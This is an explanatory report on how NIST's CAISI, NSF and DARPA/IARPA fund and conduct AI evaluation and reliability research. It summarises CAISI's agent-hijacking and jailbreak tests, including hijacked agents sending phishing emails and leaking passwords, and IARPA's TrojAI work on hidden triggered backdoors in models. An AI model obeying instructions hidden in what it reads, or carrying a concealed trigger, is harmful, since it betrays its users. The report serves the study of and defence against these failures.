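Federal pay rules probably limit hiring more than the budget does. The new staff would earn $3.7 million in the first year, so doubling every salary would cost another $3.7 million, plus benefits, out of an increase of $16 million. NIST can offer what companies can't, such as access to several rival developers' models and to classified information, and some researchers will take a large pay cut for that. The job becomes less attractive if the employer looks unstable. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had lost staff, that officials had hired and fired a director within days in April, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now the centre's acting director.

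### What the published evaluations found

CAISI's first large public evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. The same DeepSeek model also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the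 American models.

That evaluation also found that one American model performed about as well as the best DeepSeek model and cost 35% less on average. By May 2026 this result had mostly reversed. NIST compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. The testers added up the cost of using each model on tasks that both had solved. This is more informative than comparing price lists, because DeepSeek charges over twice as much as OpenAI for each new token (a fragment of text) that a user sends, but less for repeated input and for output.

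The same evaluation rates the models on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. This estimate assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every field. The results fit that assumption loosely, since the two models were nearly level in mathematics and far apart in programming.

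CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed of the recent evaluations. It describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable model available for download when it was released in June. Z.ai, a Beijing company, had placed the model roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, the private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of 4.5 and 4.0 points. The 19-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 43.8%, which is too close to GLM-5.2's score to show which of the two is better.

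For the hacking tests, CAISI used ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon researchers built from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The model gets a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that fixes it, and has to work out an attack. It earns credit in stages, from crashing the program to taking control of it. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available credit, against 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 never refused any of the ten tasks that the testers used to check its safeguards, though it turned down most openly malicious requests.

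The Chinese developer's model, GLM-5.2, did better on agent hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other downloadable models but not for as long as the American models.

CAISI acknowledges limits to this work. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a customer using Z.ai's service might see different results, especially on security. Its biology test recorded whether a model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but didn't check whether the answers were right. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, so the refusal results show only how easy it is to misuse the model through prompts.

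According to a note in an appendix, CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a special prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The best models' mathematics scores differ by less than that, so the wording of a prompt could change their order, and the published error margins would not reflect this.

NIST published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, no more than three weeks after the date on CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. CAISI and the British institute gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, an overall score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The institutes did not name the American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2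 and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

### Agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic began working with the centre when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. Their agreements with the centre are voluntary, so any company can stop taking part.

The GLM-5.2 report gives an example of what cooperation can provide. To measure how well the American models could hack, CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have. With those safeguards on, a model may refuse a task it could do, so its score would understate its ability. An outside researcher with an ordinary account could not have run the same comparison. The tested versions still had any tendency to refuse that the developers had trained into them, so their scores may still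 be somewhat low.

Other agreements cover the use and design of tests. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, has arranged for CAISI to help evaluate models for USAi, its AI platform for government staff. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with the centre. Arrangements like this stretch a small budget but make the centre's work somewhat less independent. For example, Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

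### Money that leaves NIST

NIST spends part of its AI money through other organisations. In December 2025 it announced $20 million for two centres run by MITRE, a non-profit that operates research centres for the government. One is for AI in manufacturing, and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The $20 million is nearly twice CAISI's annual budget, though it may cover more than one year.

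The centres do some evaluation, but their main purpose is to develop AI tools and get them into use. NIST is also using them for two of its contributions to the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI (NIST, 2026). Not all of the $20 million is therefore spending on evaluation science.

In 2024 NIST gave Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a joint centre on testing and evaluating modern AI systems, where NIST scientists work with the university's researchers. The university has an interest in the size of NIST's budget, and it signed the April 2026 letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked House appropriators for more AI money.

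NIST also expects to support an institute on AI for resilient manufacturing. Its 2024 competition offered up to $70 million over five years, far more than either of the other awards. The money comes from NIST's manufacturing account, outside the $56 million AI line. The institute would work mostly on using AI in factories and supply chains.

It is hard to say how much NIST gives outside organizations for AI work, because its budget document combines grants and contracts for AI, quantum science and biotechnology. In FY2025, grants in the three fields totaled $11.6 million, about 8% of what NIST obligated for them, and research contracts totaled $12.6 million. For FY2027, the administration plans to bar universities from charging publication costs to their federal awards unless a law requires the publication or an agency approves it in advance. Researchers could still post papers online for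 free, but they would need another source of money for journal fees.

### Political direction

In asking for the $5 million for research and published evaluations, NIST says it would be "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The phrase echoes the Action Plan, which also recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework.

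The administration has a reasonable argument for some of this. Many people get information from AI models, and Chinese rules require companies that offer generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so it is legitimate to test whether a model repeats official positions. CAISI has done this with some care. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that this Chinese model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, which a buyer could find useful. NIST also warned readers not to compare these scores with its DeepSeek results, because it had since expanded the set of questions.

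"American values" are much harder to test. The request doesn't define them, and Americans disagree about what they are. A mathematics benchmark can at least be compared with other mathematics benchmarks, but it isn't clear how anyone could check a score for American values, except by asking whether the administration in office approves of it. NIST could avoid the problem by testing narrower things, such as whether a model will state the arguments on both sides of a policy dispute.

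The choice of models is also political. Every evaluation of a named model that NIST has listed since the centre became CAISI is of a Chinese model, with American models included only for comparison. The centre is following the Action Plan, which asked for evaluations of Chinese models. As a result, readers of the published reports learn much more about the faults of DeepSeek than about those of ChatGPT.

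The centre does not appear to have slanted its findings against Chinese AI. Lutnick used the first DeepSeek evaluation to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", but the centre later reported that a DeepSeek model was cheaper than its American rival on most tests, and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. It would have been unlikely to publish either finding if it were only producing arguments against Chinese AI.

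The dispute over publication is more serious. In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that White House officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented that month's executive order on advanced AI. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Officials worried that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of a new classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. According to the *Journal*'s sources, some in the administration thought this process duplicated CAISI's work.

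Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of which attacks a model can carry out, and which prompts get it to help, is useful to an attacker. That is a reason to withhold those details, and perhaps whole reports on hacking or weapons, but a weak reason to withhold a mathematics score or a description of a test method.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made a similar distinction in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the National Security Agency's role, but argued that open results help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

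The pause was either short or partial. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so it came out about five weeks or more after the order. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and one on GLM-5.3 came after that model's release in August. The Associated Press story in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" was therefore too broad, unless it referred to American models or to a lull in the autumn. Guidance on methods has also continued, with a November draft on uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. NIST will take comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

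Critics also point to weaker protection for the staff. In an October letter, Senator Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objected that the Commerce Department had removed explicit bans on political interference in August from its scientific integrity policy, which covers NIST (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). His main examples concern the census, and he offers no case of anyone changing an AI result. Others told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The AP story puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets.

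Outside researchers can check much of what CAISI publishes about Chinese models, because they can download the models and repeat the public tests. They cannot do this for its tests of unreleased American models. If an official softened or withheld a finding from those tests, probably nobody outside the government and the company would know.

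## How the National Science Foundation funds university research on dependable AI

NSF relies on grants to universities for AI research and has no AI laboratory of its own. "We don't have in-house researchers that are doing this work," Michael Littman, then head of one of its computing divisions, told a conference in 2023, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*.

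### How a grant gets made

The process usually starts with a solicitation, in which NSF describes the research it wants and explains how to apply. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF's 2023 programme on AI safety, followed the usual process. Applicants had three months to write a project description of up to 15 pages. A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator at NSF, then chose outside experts, usually three to ten, to review each proposal. Applicants could suggest reviewers and name people they preferred not to have as reviewers.

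Reviewers judge a proposal's "intellectual merit", meaning how far it could advance knowledge, and its "broader impacts", meaning its possible benefits to society. The programme officer weighs their advice and recommends to the division director whether to fund the proposal. A separate office then checks the budget, and only that office can commit money. NSF tries to tell applicants the result within six months of the deadline.

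NSF loosened its rules for reviewing proposals in December 2025. According to Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, a proposal now needs two reviews instead of three, one can come from NSF staff, and reviewers no longer have to meet as a panel. This should speed up decisions, but it also gives more influence to whoever handles the proposal inside the agency.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) estimates that 18% of research proposals were funded in FY2025, with an average grant of $192,400 a year for three years. In Zhang's *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF* (2026), the astronomer Marcel Agüeros says that an ordinary NSF grant exists mainly to pay junior researchers.

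Grants like these suit questions that will still matter in five years, such as how a robot can detect that it is in a situation unlike anything in its training data. A doctoral student can spend three years on that question, and the answer won't go out of date when a company releases a new model. Grants are much less suitable for testing particular models, because the models named in the proposal may be obsolete by the time NSF has made its decision and the professor has hired a student.

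Computing costs are another problem. Suppose a team wants to measure how consistently 15 AI agents perform on 1,000 tasks, with ten attempts at each. At 50 cents a run, the 150,000 runs would cost $75,000, or 39% of the average annual grant. The team would have to spend much of that again when new models came out.

### What NSF wanted as evidence of safety

Littman wanted software engineers to adopt the safety habits of people who build bridges and aircraft. He told Federal News Network that the unsolved problem was how to keep software safe while it continues to learn from new data.

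The solicitation required each proposal to define safety, describe the parts of the system that learn, explain how the team would establish that the whole system was safe, and say how the team would check its methods. NSF returned proposals without review if any of these sections was missing. Safety claims had to be precise and supported by analysis that experiments, mathematical proof or both could confirm.

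An example shows why NSF did not want to rely on testing alone. Suppose the makers of a delivery robot claim that it completes at least 99.9% of its trips on dry pavement without hitting anyone. If the true collision rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no collisions in n test trips would be 0.999ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. They therefore need about 3,000 trips without a collision to support the claim with 95% confidence. To show that the robot hits someone on fewer than one trip in a million, they would need about three million. Tests on dry pavement would also not show how safe the robot is on wet pavement.

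One funded project, at the University of Pennsylvania, draws on conformal prediction, a method for putting a reliable margin of error around a model's predictions. For example, if a model has made 99 predictions of where a pedestrian would be, and the 90th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the next error has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than that, even if the model is inaccurate. In general, with n past errors and an acceptable failure rate α, the margin is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest error.

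The guarantee holds only if the next case comes from the same mix of situations as the past ones, so a snowstorm could invalidate it. Several other projects addressed this problem, including one at Virginia Tech and Berkeley on power systems during rare events and one at Wisconsin on detecting data unlike the data a model was trained on.

### The projects

NSF planned to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. It expected to make about nine awards in each round. Up to five would provide as much as $800,000 over up to three years, and up to four would provide as much as $1.5 million over up to four years.

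In October 2023 NSF announced the first round, which gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most were about robots, vehicles or other machines. Only two, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois, were mainly about generative AI, although ChatGPT had come out six months before the first deadline. NSF's demand for a precise definition of safety probably favoured robots, because a collision is much easier to define than a harmful answer.

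Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, describes another Pennsylvania project, shared with Berkeley. The researchers first train a robot on varied and deliberately difficult conditions to prepare it for hazards they can predict. They also want a theory of which data matter most for safety. For example, a four-legged robot learns much more from slipping once on a patch of oil than from hours on flat ground. Once in use, the robot has to recognise situations outside its training and balance staying safe against learning more about the new hazard. The researchers then use the new data in the next round of design.

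The team planned to test this with a search-and-rescue robot on unpredictable terrain. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," the lead researcher, Nikolai Matni, told Mallon. That is reasonable in a robotics laboratory, but the method would be harder to use in a hospital, because the failures that provide the most useful data there also hurt patients.

Other first-round projects are closer to evaluation science. Researchers at the University of Virginia are building a system that finds rare but realistic traffic situations in which self-driving software fails and uses them to improve the software. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a joint project with Nebraska to develop two kinds of safety assessment, one that gives a yes-or-no answer and another that gives a measurement.

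A team at the University of Illinois, with partners in South Carolina, is working on what to do when a learned controller becomes unsafe. The university describes a design that switches a vehicle between controllers, so that the vehicle can benefit from a high-performance one without depending on it in an emergency.

The second round included more work on language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) describes an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois, who want to measure false and inconsistent answers automatically. People usually label a model's answers by hand, which is slow, and they often disagree. Zhao and Zhang planned to use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

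Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot the same dosage question ten times, and it answers 10 milligrams nine times and 20 milligrams once. When they reword the question and ask it ten more times, the chatbot gives each answer five times. Turning the first set of answers into the second requires changing four of the ten by 10 milligrams, an average of 4 milligrams per answer. That average is the optimal transport distance between the two sets, and it would be zero if the rewording had made no difference.

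A chatbot that always gave the same wrong dose would also score zero, so consistency can't be the only test. Zhao and Zhang also planned to compare answers with documents from the internet, although that check depends on the documents being accurate.

Purdue received a second-round award to find and repair software faults in self-driving vehicles in near-collisions. Georgia Tech engineer Kyriakos Vamvoudakis received $400,000 to combine a learning approach that uses a model of its surroundings with one that does not, according to Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence*.

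It is too early to judge the programme by its results. The Purdue and Georgia Tech projects run from October 2024 to September 2027, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machines. Researchers must give NSF a public summary of their results within 120 days of finishing, so these two are due by late January 2028, four years after the teams applied. By then, findings about the language models of 2024 will mostly be of historical interest, though theorems about safe controllers will still hold.

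NSF has archived the programme, and researchers can no longer apply. NSF had planned only two rounds, so the archiving does not mean the programme was cancelled.

### Private money in a public programme

Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. This was a good deal for a funder worried about AI risk, since NSF put in three dollars for every one from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also gained access to NSF's reviewers and to engineers who might never have applied to a philanthropic foundation. The contribution let NSF fund a third more research than it could have with its own $15 million.

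Private funding risks giving the funder influence over how the government spends public money. Open Philanthropy classed its grant under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF's list of dangers included systems that are good at pursuing an objective nobody intended, a common worry among people who study those risks. A computer scientist who thought ordinary software faults mattered more could fairly ask why this subject got its own programme.

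NSF limited the funders' influence over the awards. The funders could observe the review process and read proposals, unsigned reviews and summaries of panel discussions, but NSF made the decisions. The funders' employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The first round also gives little sign that the funders controlled the outcome, since a funder concerned mainly with advanced AI would probably not have chosen so many projects on robots and power systems.

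Applicants still had to show unpublished ideas to a private organisation that might also be funding their competitors. Sharing those ideas could help them if the organisation liked a proposal that NSF had rejected. The arrangement would be more worrying if NSF came to rely on it, because a private funder can lose interest in a subject much faster than Congress can replace the money.

### What the programme's share leaves out

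NSF spent more than $800 million on AI in FY2023, including about 500 new projects. The first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems totaled $10.9 million, or about 1.4% of that spending, and some of the money came from Open Philanthropy. If half of Open Philanthropy's $5 million went into the first round, NSF itself paid $8.4 million, or about 1% of its AI spending.

Neither percentage measures everything NSF spends on making AI dependable, because its regular programmes also fund such work. Robust Intelligence covers the strengths and limits of the main AI algorithms, and Human-Centered Computing includes research on systems that can explain their conclusions. But these programmes also fund plenty of research that has little to do with reliability, so counting all of their money would overstate the total.

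Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded research on defending AI against attackers, probably because an existing NSF security programme already paid for it. In 2018 that programme funded a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning with $10 million over five years, according to AIwire's *NSF Funds Cybersecurity, Trusted AI Research* (2018). The centre received nearly as much as all 11 projects in the first safety round combined.

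Some of the awards closest to evaluation science are small and come from programmes with unrelated names. NSF's *OpenTrustLLM* is a $300,000 project, funded through a programme for open-source software, to build a shared framework for judging whether language models are trustworthy. HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a $275,000 award to a small company working on the reliability of language models. A third award, of up to $100,000 according to GrantEngine, is for planning shared infrastructure for safety evaluations. Anyone who wanted the total would have to read the descriptions of hundreds of grants and decide which to count.

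### Institutes and testbeds

NSF also funds National AI Research Institutes, which bring together universities, companies and public agencies around a theme. The one most concerned with trust is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which includes the University of Maryland. TRAILS passes on some of its money in small grants. UMIACS's *TRAILS AI Institute Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024) reports five grants, worth $685,000 in total, for work on subjects such as AI-generated health information and people's trust in self-driving cars.

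An institute can support lawyers, social scientists and engineers working on the same question, which is difficult with a grant to one professor. That matters for evaluation, because an accurate system can still fail if its users trust it too much or too little. For FY2027, however, NSF plans to direct new spending on the institutes mainly toward AI for science and the combination of AI with quantum technology.

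NSF still lists interpretability, control and robustness among its research subjects for FY2027, but gives no dollar amount for them. It also plans to support AI testbeds and "programmable cloud labs", where researchers could test AI that helps run laboratory experiments. NSF describes the testbeds partly as a way to bring products to market. They may produce useful measurements of reliability, but a company trying to launch a product has different priorities from a researcher studying how it fails.

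The newest effort is AI Forge, which NSF and DARPA announced in 2026 with help from CAISI. Frontier AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose 15 research problems in interpretability, control and resistance to attack. University teams will propose projects on these problems and should get access to the most advanced models and very large amounts of computing power. A non-profit will run the forum that funds and manages the work.

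AI Forge avoids some of the drawbacks of ordinary grants. Its organisers will review the list of problems every six months, so the research can follow changes in the technology. They will have to be careful about how often they change direction, though, because doctoral students cannot keep switching thesis topics. AI Forge's focus on national security also means it may do little for schools or hospitals that want to know whether an AI product works.

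### Computing time instead of cash

In January 2024 NSF began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to shared computing power, data and models instead of money. According to Granted AI's *Complete Guide to NSF AI Funding 2026*, NSF, the Energy Department and 28 private partners contribute to NAIRR, which has supported more than 400 research teams. Universities, non-profits and public agencies can apply, as can start-ups that already have federal grants. Graduate students need only a letter from their adviser.

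The pilot was unusually favourable to research on dependable AI. The goals for the first group of projects included testing AI systems, making them more accurate and reliable, and reducing their vulnerability to attack, according to the Drexel Magazine article *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. Drexel's project used brain-inspired algorithms to make language models more transparent and easier to oversee.

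For a team that needs 150,000 test runs, free computing may be worth more than a larger grant. Most teams will still need a grant to pay people to design the tests and study the results. Companies donate some of the resources, which may create a conflict of interest. A researcher testing a model whose developer provided the access might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result if that access could end.

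NSF wants to turn the pilot into a lasting service. It invited proposals, due in February 2026, for an operations centre that would receive up to $35 million over five years. That averages at most $7 million a year, which would pay for staff to run the service but would not buy much computing power by AI companies' standards. The CREATE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would establish the resource in law. NSF is also planning state and regional computing hubs, mainly for scientists who use AI in their research.

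### Fewer grants since 2025

In April and May 2025 the administration terminated 1,752 NSF grants worth $1.4 billion, by Granted AI's count. NSF's director resigned during the same period. The totals don't show how many of these grants concerned dependable AI.

The number of new awards also fell. AAU, an association of research universities, cites figures from the monitoring group Grant Witness showing that NSF made about 8,650 awards in FY2025, the fewest since 1985. The average for the previous four years was about 11,380. NSF's total spending on grants hardly changed, according to an analysis by the journal *Science* that Briefly summarised. An agency can spend the same amount on fewer awards by making each one larger or by paying for more years of each award in advance.

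NSF also committed less money in FY2026. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reported that by 17 September NSF had made 6,200 awards and committed $6.3 billion, compared with 8,600 awards and $8.1 billion a year earlier. NSF can carry the unspent money into the next year, so researchers may still receive it, but it would come too late for students who needed a salary in 2026.

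Zhang cites a report in *Nature* that the White House was holding back $1 billion of NSF's budget for a project called Grand Research Challenges. Republicans on the House Science Committee replied in June that NSF's total funding was in line with previous years. Given September's figures, that is probably not true for the year as a whole.

The money that NSF did give out shifted away from the parts of the agency that fund most basic research. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, compares FY2024 with FY2026, two years in which NSF's research account was exactly the same size. The directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%, while the six traditional research directorates, including computing, shrank by a combined 16%. Congress had said in its FY2026 spending agreement that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its FY2024 level, but all six did.

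NSF also abolished the 37 divisions inside those directorates, including the three that had run Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Its account for staff and operations fell 21%, from $448 million in FY2025 to $355 million in FY2026. That account also pays for expenses such as rent, so staffing may have fallen by a different percentage. But NSF now has less money to employ the people a new AI safety programme would need to write a solicitation, find qualified reviewers and read the proposals.

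The president's FY2027 request would go much further. Dollar amounts in the table are in millions and come from NSF's budget request.

| | FY2025 plan | FY2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NSF | 8,826.0 | 3,963.2 | −55% |
| AI research and education across NSF | 965.2 | 655.2 | −32% |
| Computing directorate | 932.7 | 346.3 | −63% |
| Expected number of research grants | 5,800 | 2,100 | −64% |
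| Success rate of research proposals | 18% | 7% | −11 points |

AI fares better than most subjects in this budget request, but the computing directorate, which ran the safety programme, faces deeper cuts than NSF as a whole. A larger share of AI funding would therefore probably go to uses other than safety, such as AI for scientific discovery. Congress is unlikely to enact these cuts in full, given the House and Senate bills.

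NSF is also experimenting with larger and faster awards. Its *August 2026 Notices of Funding Opportunity for Foundational Research* (2026) offers more than $1.5 billion through 12 calls, which mix long awards with quick, short grants for testing an idea. Short grants could suit evaluation research because a team could study a model while people were still using it. NSF's new X-Labs programme will give teams $10 million to $50 million a year under contracts tied to milestones, which could pay for very large tests. But even the smallest of these contracts would cost almost as much in one year as the whole first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which supported 11 approaches for several years.

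The effects on AI reliability research are clearer in individual cases than in the totals. *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence* (Deng, 2026) describes the case of Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin. He still applies to NSF but is increasingly looking to private foundations and companies such as Honda and Lockheed Martin. He has not yet found money to study how self-driving vehicles in a fleet could learn from each other's mistakes. His work benefits from the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, and he told Deng that some of the administration's new ways of funding AI look promising.

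The supply of young researchers is shrinking as well. Deng reports that 55 leading universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students in autumn 2026 than a year earlier, after a substantial fall the year before. Those figures cover every subject, and AI admissions may have done better than most because companies also pay for students in the field. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will typically finish in the early 2030s, so if AI evaluation loses people, NIST and the companies that hire from the same universities won't notice for several years.

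## How defence and intelligence agencies fund AI reliability research and testing

DARPA and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, hire teams to reach a stated goal by a stated date and can stop paying those that fall behind. NSF, by contrast, mostly lets the researchers it funds choose their own direction. The military also has offices that test the AI systems it plans to use. Their job is to judge a particular product, whether or not the results apply more widely.

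### How a programme runs

Each DARPA programme has a manager, whom the agency typically hires from a university, a company or the armed forces for three to five years. The manager has to persuade the agency's leaders that an idea is worth funding, usually by answering a list of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the 1970s, drew up. One question is what tests would show success halfway through and at the end.

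DARPA publishes a call with numerical goals for each phase, and several teams win contracts to work on the same problem using different methods. A separate team tests what they produce. At the end of a phase, the programme manager compares the results with the goals and can drop a team or end the programme. IARPA works in much the same way and often has a government laboratory do the testing.

NSF mainly requires grant holders to submit a yearly report, while the government team for AI Quantified, a current DARPA programme, planned monthly calls with every lead researcher, visits to their laboratories and a formal evaluation after 18 months. Close supervision of this kind suits problems on which people can agree what counts as progress better than it suits open-ended questions, because a team that finds a more interesting problem still has to meet the original target. Teams may also learn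 to do well on the programme's tests without solving the underlying problem, which is a particular concern in research on how to test AI.

### What earlier programmes found

DARPA started Assured Autonomy in 2017 to study how engineers could show that a system is safe when it keeps learning after delivery. An ordinary safety certificate covers a fixed design, so the programme's teams wanted an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe, that would incorporate new evidence while the system was running.

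Researchers at Berkeley tested an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network used camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centre line. They used a flight simulator to search automatically through conditions such as time of day and cloud cover, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the line or left the runway. They traced several failures to their causes and retrained the network, which eliminated some of the failures. A search like this can find faults but can't show that none remain. In 2022 DARPA began a successor programme on systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules, partly because engineers can check rules more easily than neural networks.

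Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which began in 2019, dealt with deliberate attacks, such as a printed pattern that makes an object detector misread a scene. Some teams built defences, while others, including IBM, MITRE and Google researchers, built a shared testbed, a software toolbox and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of such patterns in real places.

GARD probably improved the testing of defences more than the defences themselves. Researchers had learned that a defence could look strong in its inventors' own trials and then fail against an attack designed for it. A shared testbed let evaluators run many defences against the same attacks. No team found a defence that works against all of them. DARPA planned to pass the tools to the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2024.

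IARPA's TrojAI programme, which also began in 2019, funded research on whether a buyer can tell that someone has tampered with a finished model. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off, so the model passes ordinary tests. NIST trained large sets of models, put trojans in about half, and gave the research teams some labelled examples. The teams submitted detectors, which NIST tested on models the teams had never seen.

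Each detector had to give the probability that each model contained a trojan. NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Assigning 50% every time scores ln 2, or 0.693. The target was half that, 0.347, which is the score for giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% scores 4.6 on that model.

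Several teams met the target for models that classify images. Later rounds moved to other kinds of model, including language models, and a detector that worked in one round often needed rebuilding for the next. The teams also had a set of labelled models with similar tampering, which a real buyer would lack. NIST made the test models public, so researchers can still use them, and IARPA followed with a programme on the weaknesses of large language models.

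### AI Quantified

In June 2024, DARPA called for proposals for AI Quantified (AIQ), a programme to work out when an AI system's performance can be guaranteed on something it has not yet been tested on. DARPA's *AIQ* page compares current AI tests to quizzes for people and points out that a model may answer the same question differently after a simple rewording. Patrick Shafto, the programme manager, said the solution "all boils down to math" in DARPA's launch statement (2024).

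DARPA's funding call *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) attributes some of the field's confusion to poor scoring. Researchers had reported that large models suddenly acquire abilities as they grow. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and a benchmark gives credit only for a perfect answer. The score is then p¹⁰, which rises from 11% to 35% to 90% as p rises from 80% to 90% to 99%. Steady improvement in the underlying skill therefore looks like a sudden jump on the benchmark.

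DARPA divided the work into three levels.

| Level | What a theory should predict | Some of the mathematics that DARPA suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Specific problems | Results on an untested problem, from results on similar ones | Lipschitz continuity, information bounds, scaling laws |
| Classes of problems | Results on a whole class, from the skills it needs | Hidden skills, composition, topology |
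| Natural classes | Which model design will suit a given class | Optimal transport, algebraic geometry |

Lipschitz continuity is the easiest of these to explain. Let f(x) be the probability that a model answers question x correctly, and let d(x, y) measure how different two questions are. The function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for all pairs of questions,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y).

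Suppose the model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, and a rewording of it lies at distance 0.1. If L is 0.5, the model must answer the rewording correctly at least 90% of the time. If L is 20, the formula allows the probability to change by up to 2, which is no help because a probability can't change by more than 1. For large neural networks, the provable values of L tend to be far too large to be useful. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure the distance between two questions.

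Any such guarantee needs an assumption that connects the tested cases with the untested ones. Conformal prediction, which one of the NSF projects uses, assumes that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. AIQ's teams can try other assumptions, such as that a few shared skills explain the results on many tasks. Researchers can then prove what follows from an assumption, but someone still has to check whether it holds for a real model.

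DARPA separated theory from testing and barred any organisation from winning a leading or supporting role in both. The theory teams first test their results on their own data, and the test teams then try them at larger scale. DARPA named several open models for these trials, including the language model Llama. It also planned to alter the models through further training, apparently to imitate closed models whose workings the teams would not know.

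For specific problems, the goal is to predict a test result to within 5%, and how hard that is depends on the test. Someone who has seen a model's score on half of a large benchmark can usually predict its score on the other half that closely, without any theory, by guessing the same number. Meeting the goal is a much more meaningful achievement if the new questions differ from the old ones.

A good theory can also fail by chance. If a model's true success rate is 80% and a theory predicts exactly that, the score on a 100-item test will differ from the prediction by more than 5 percentage points about one time in six. With 1,000 items, a gap that large would almost never occur.
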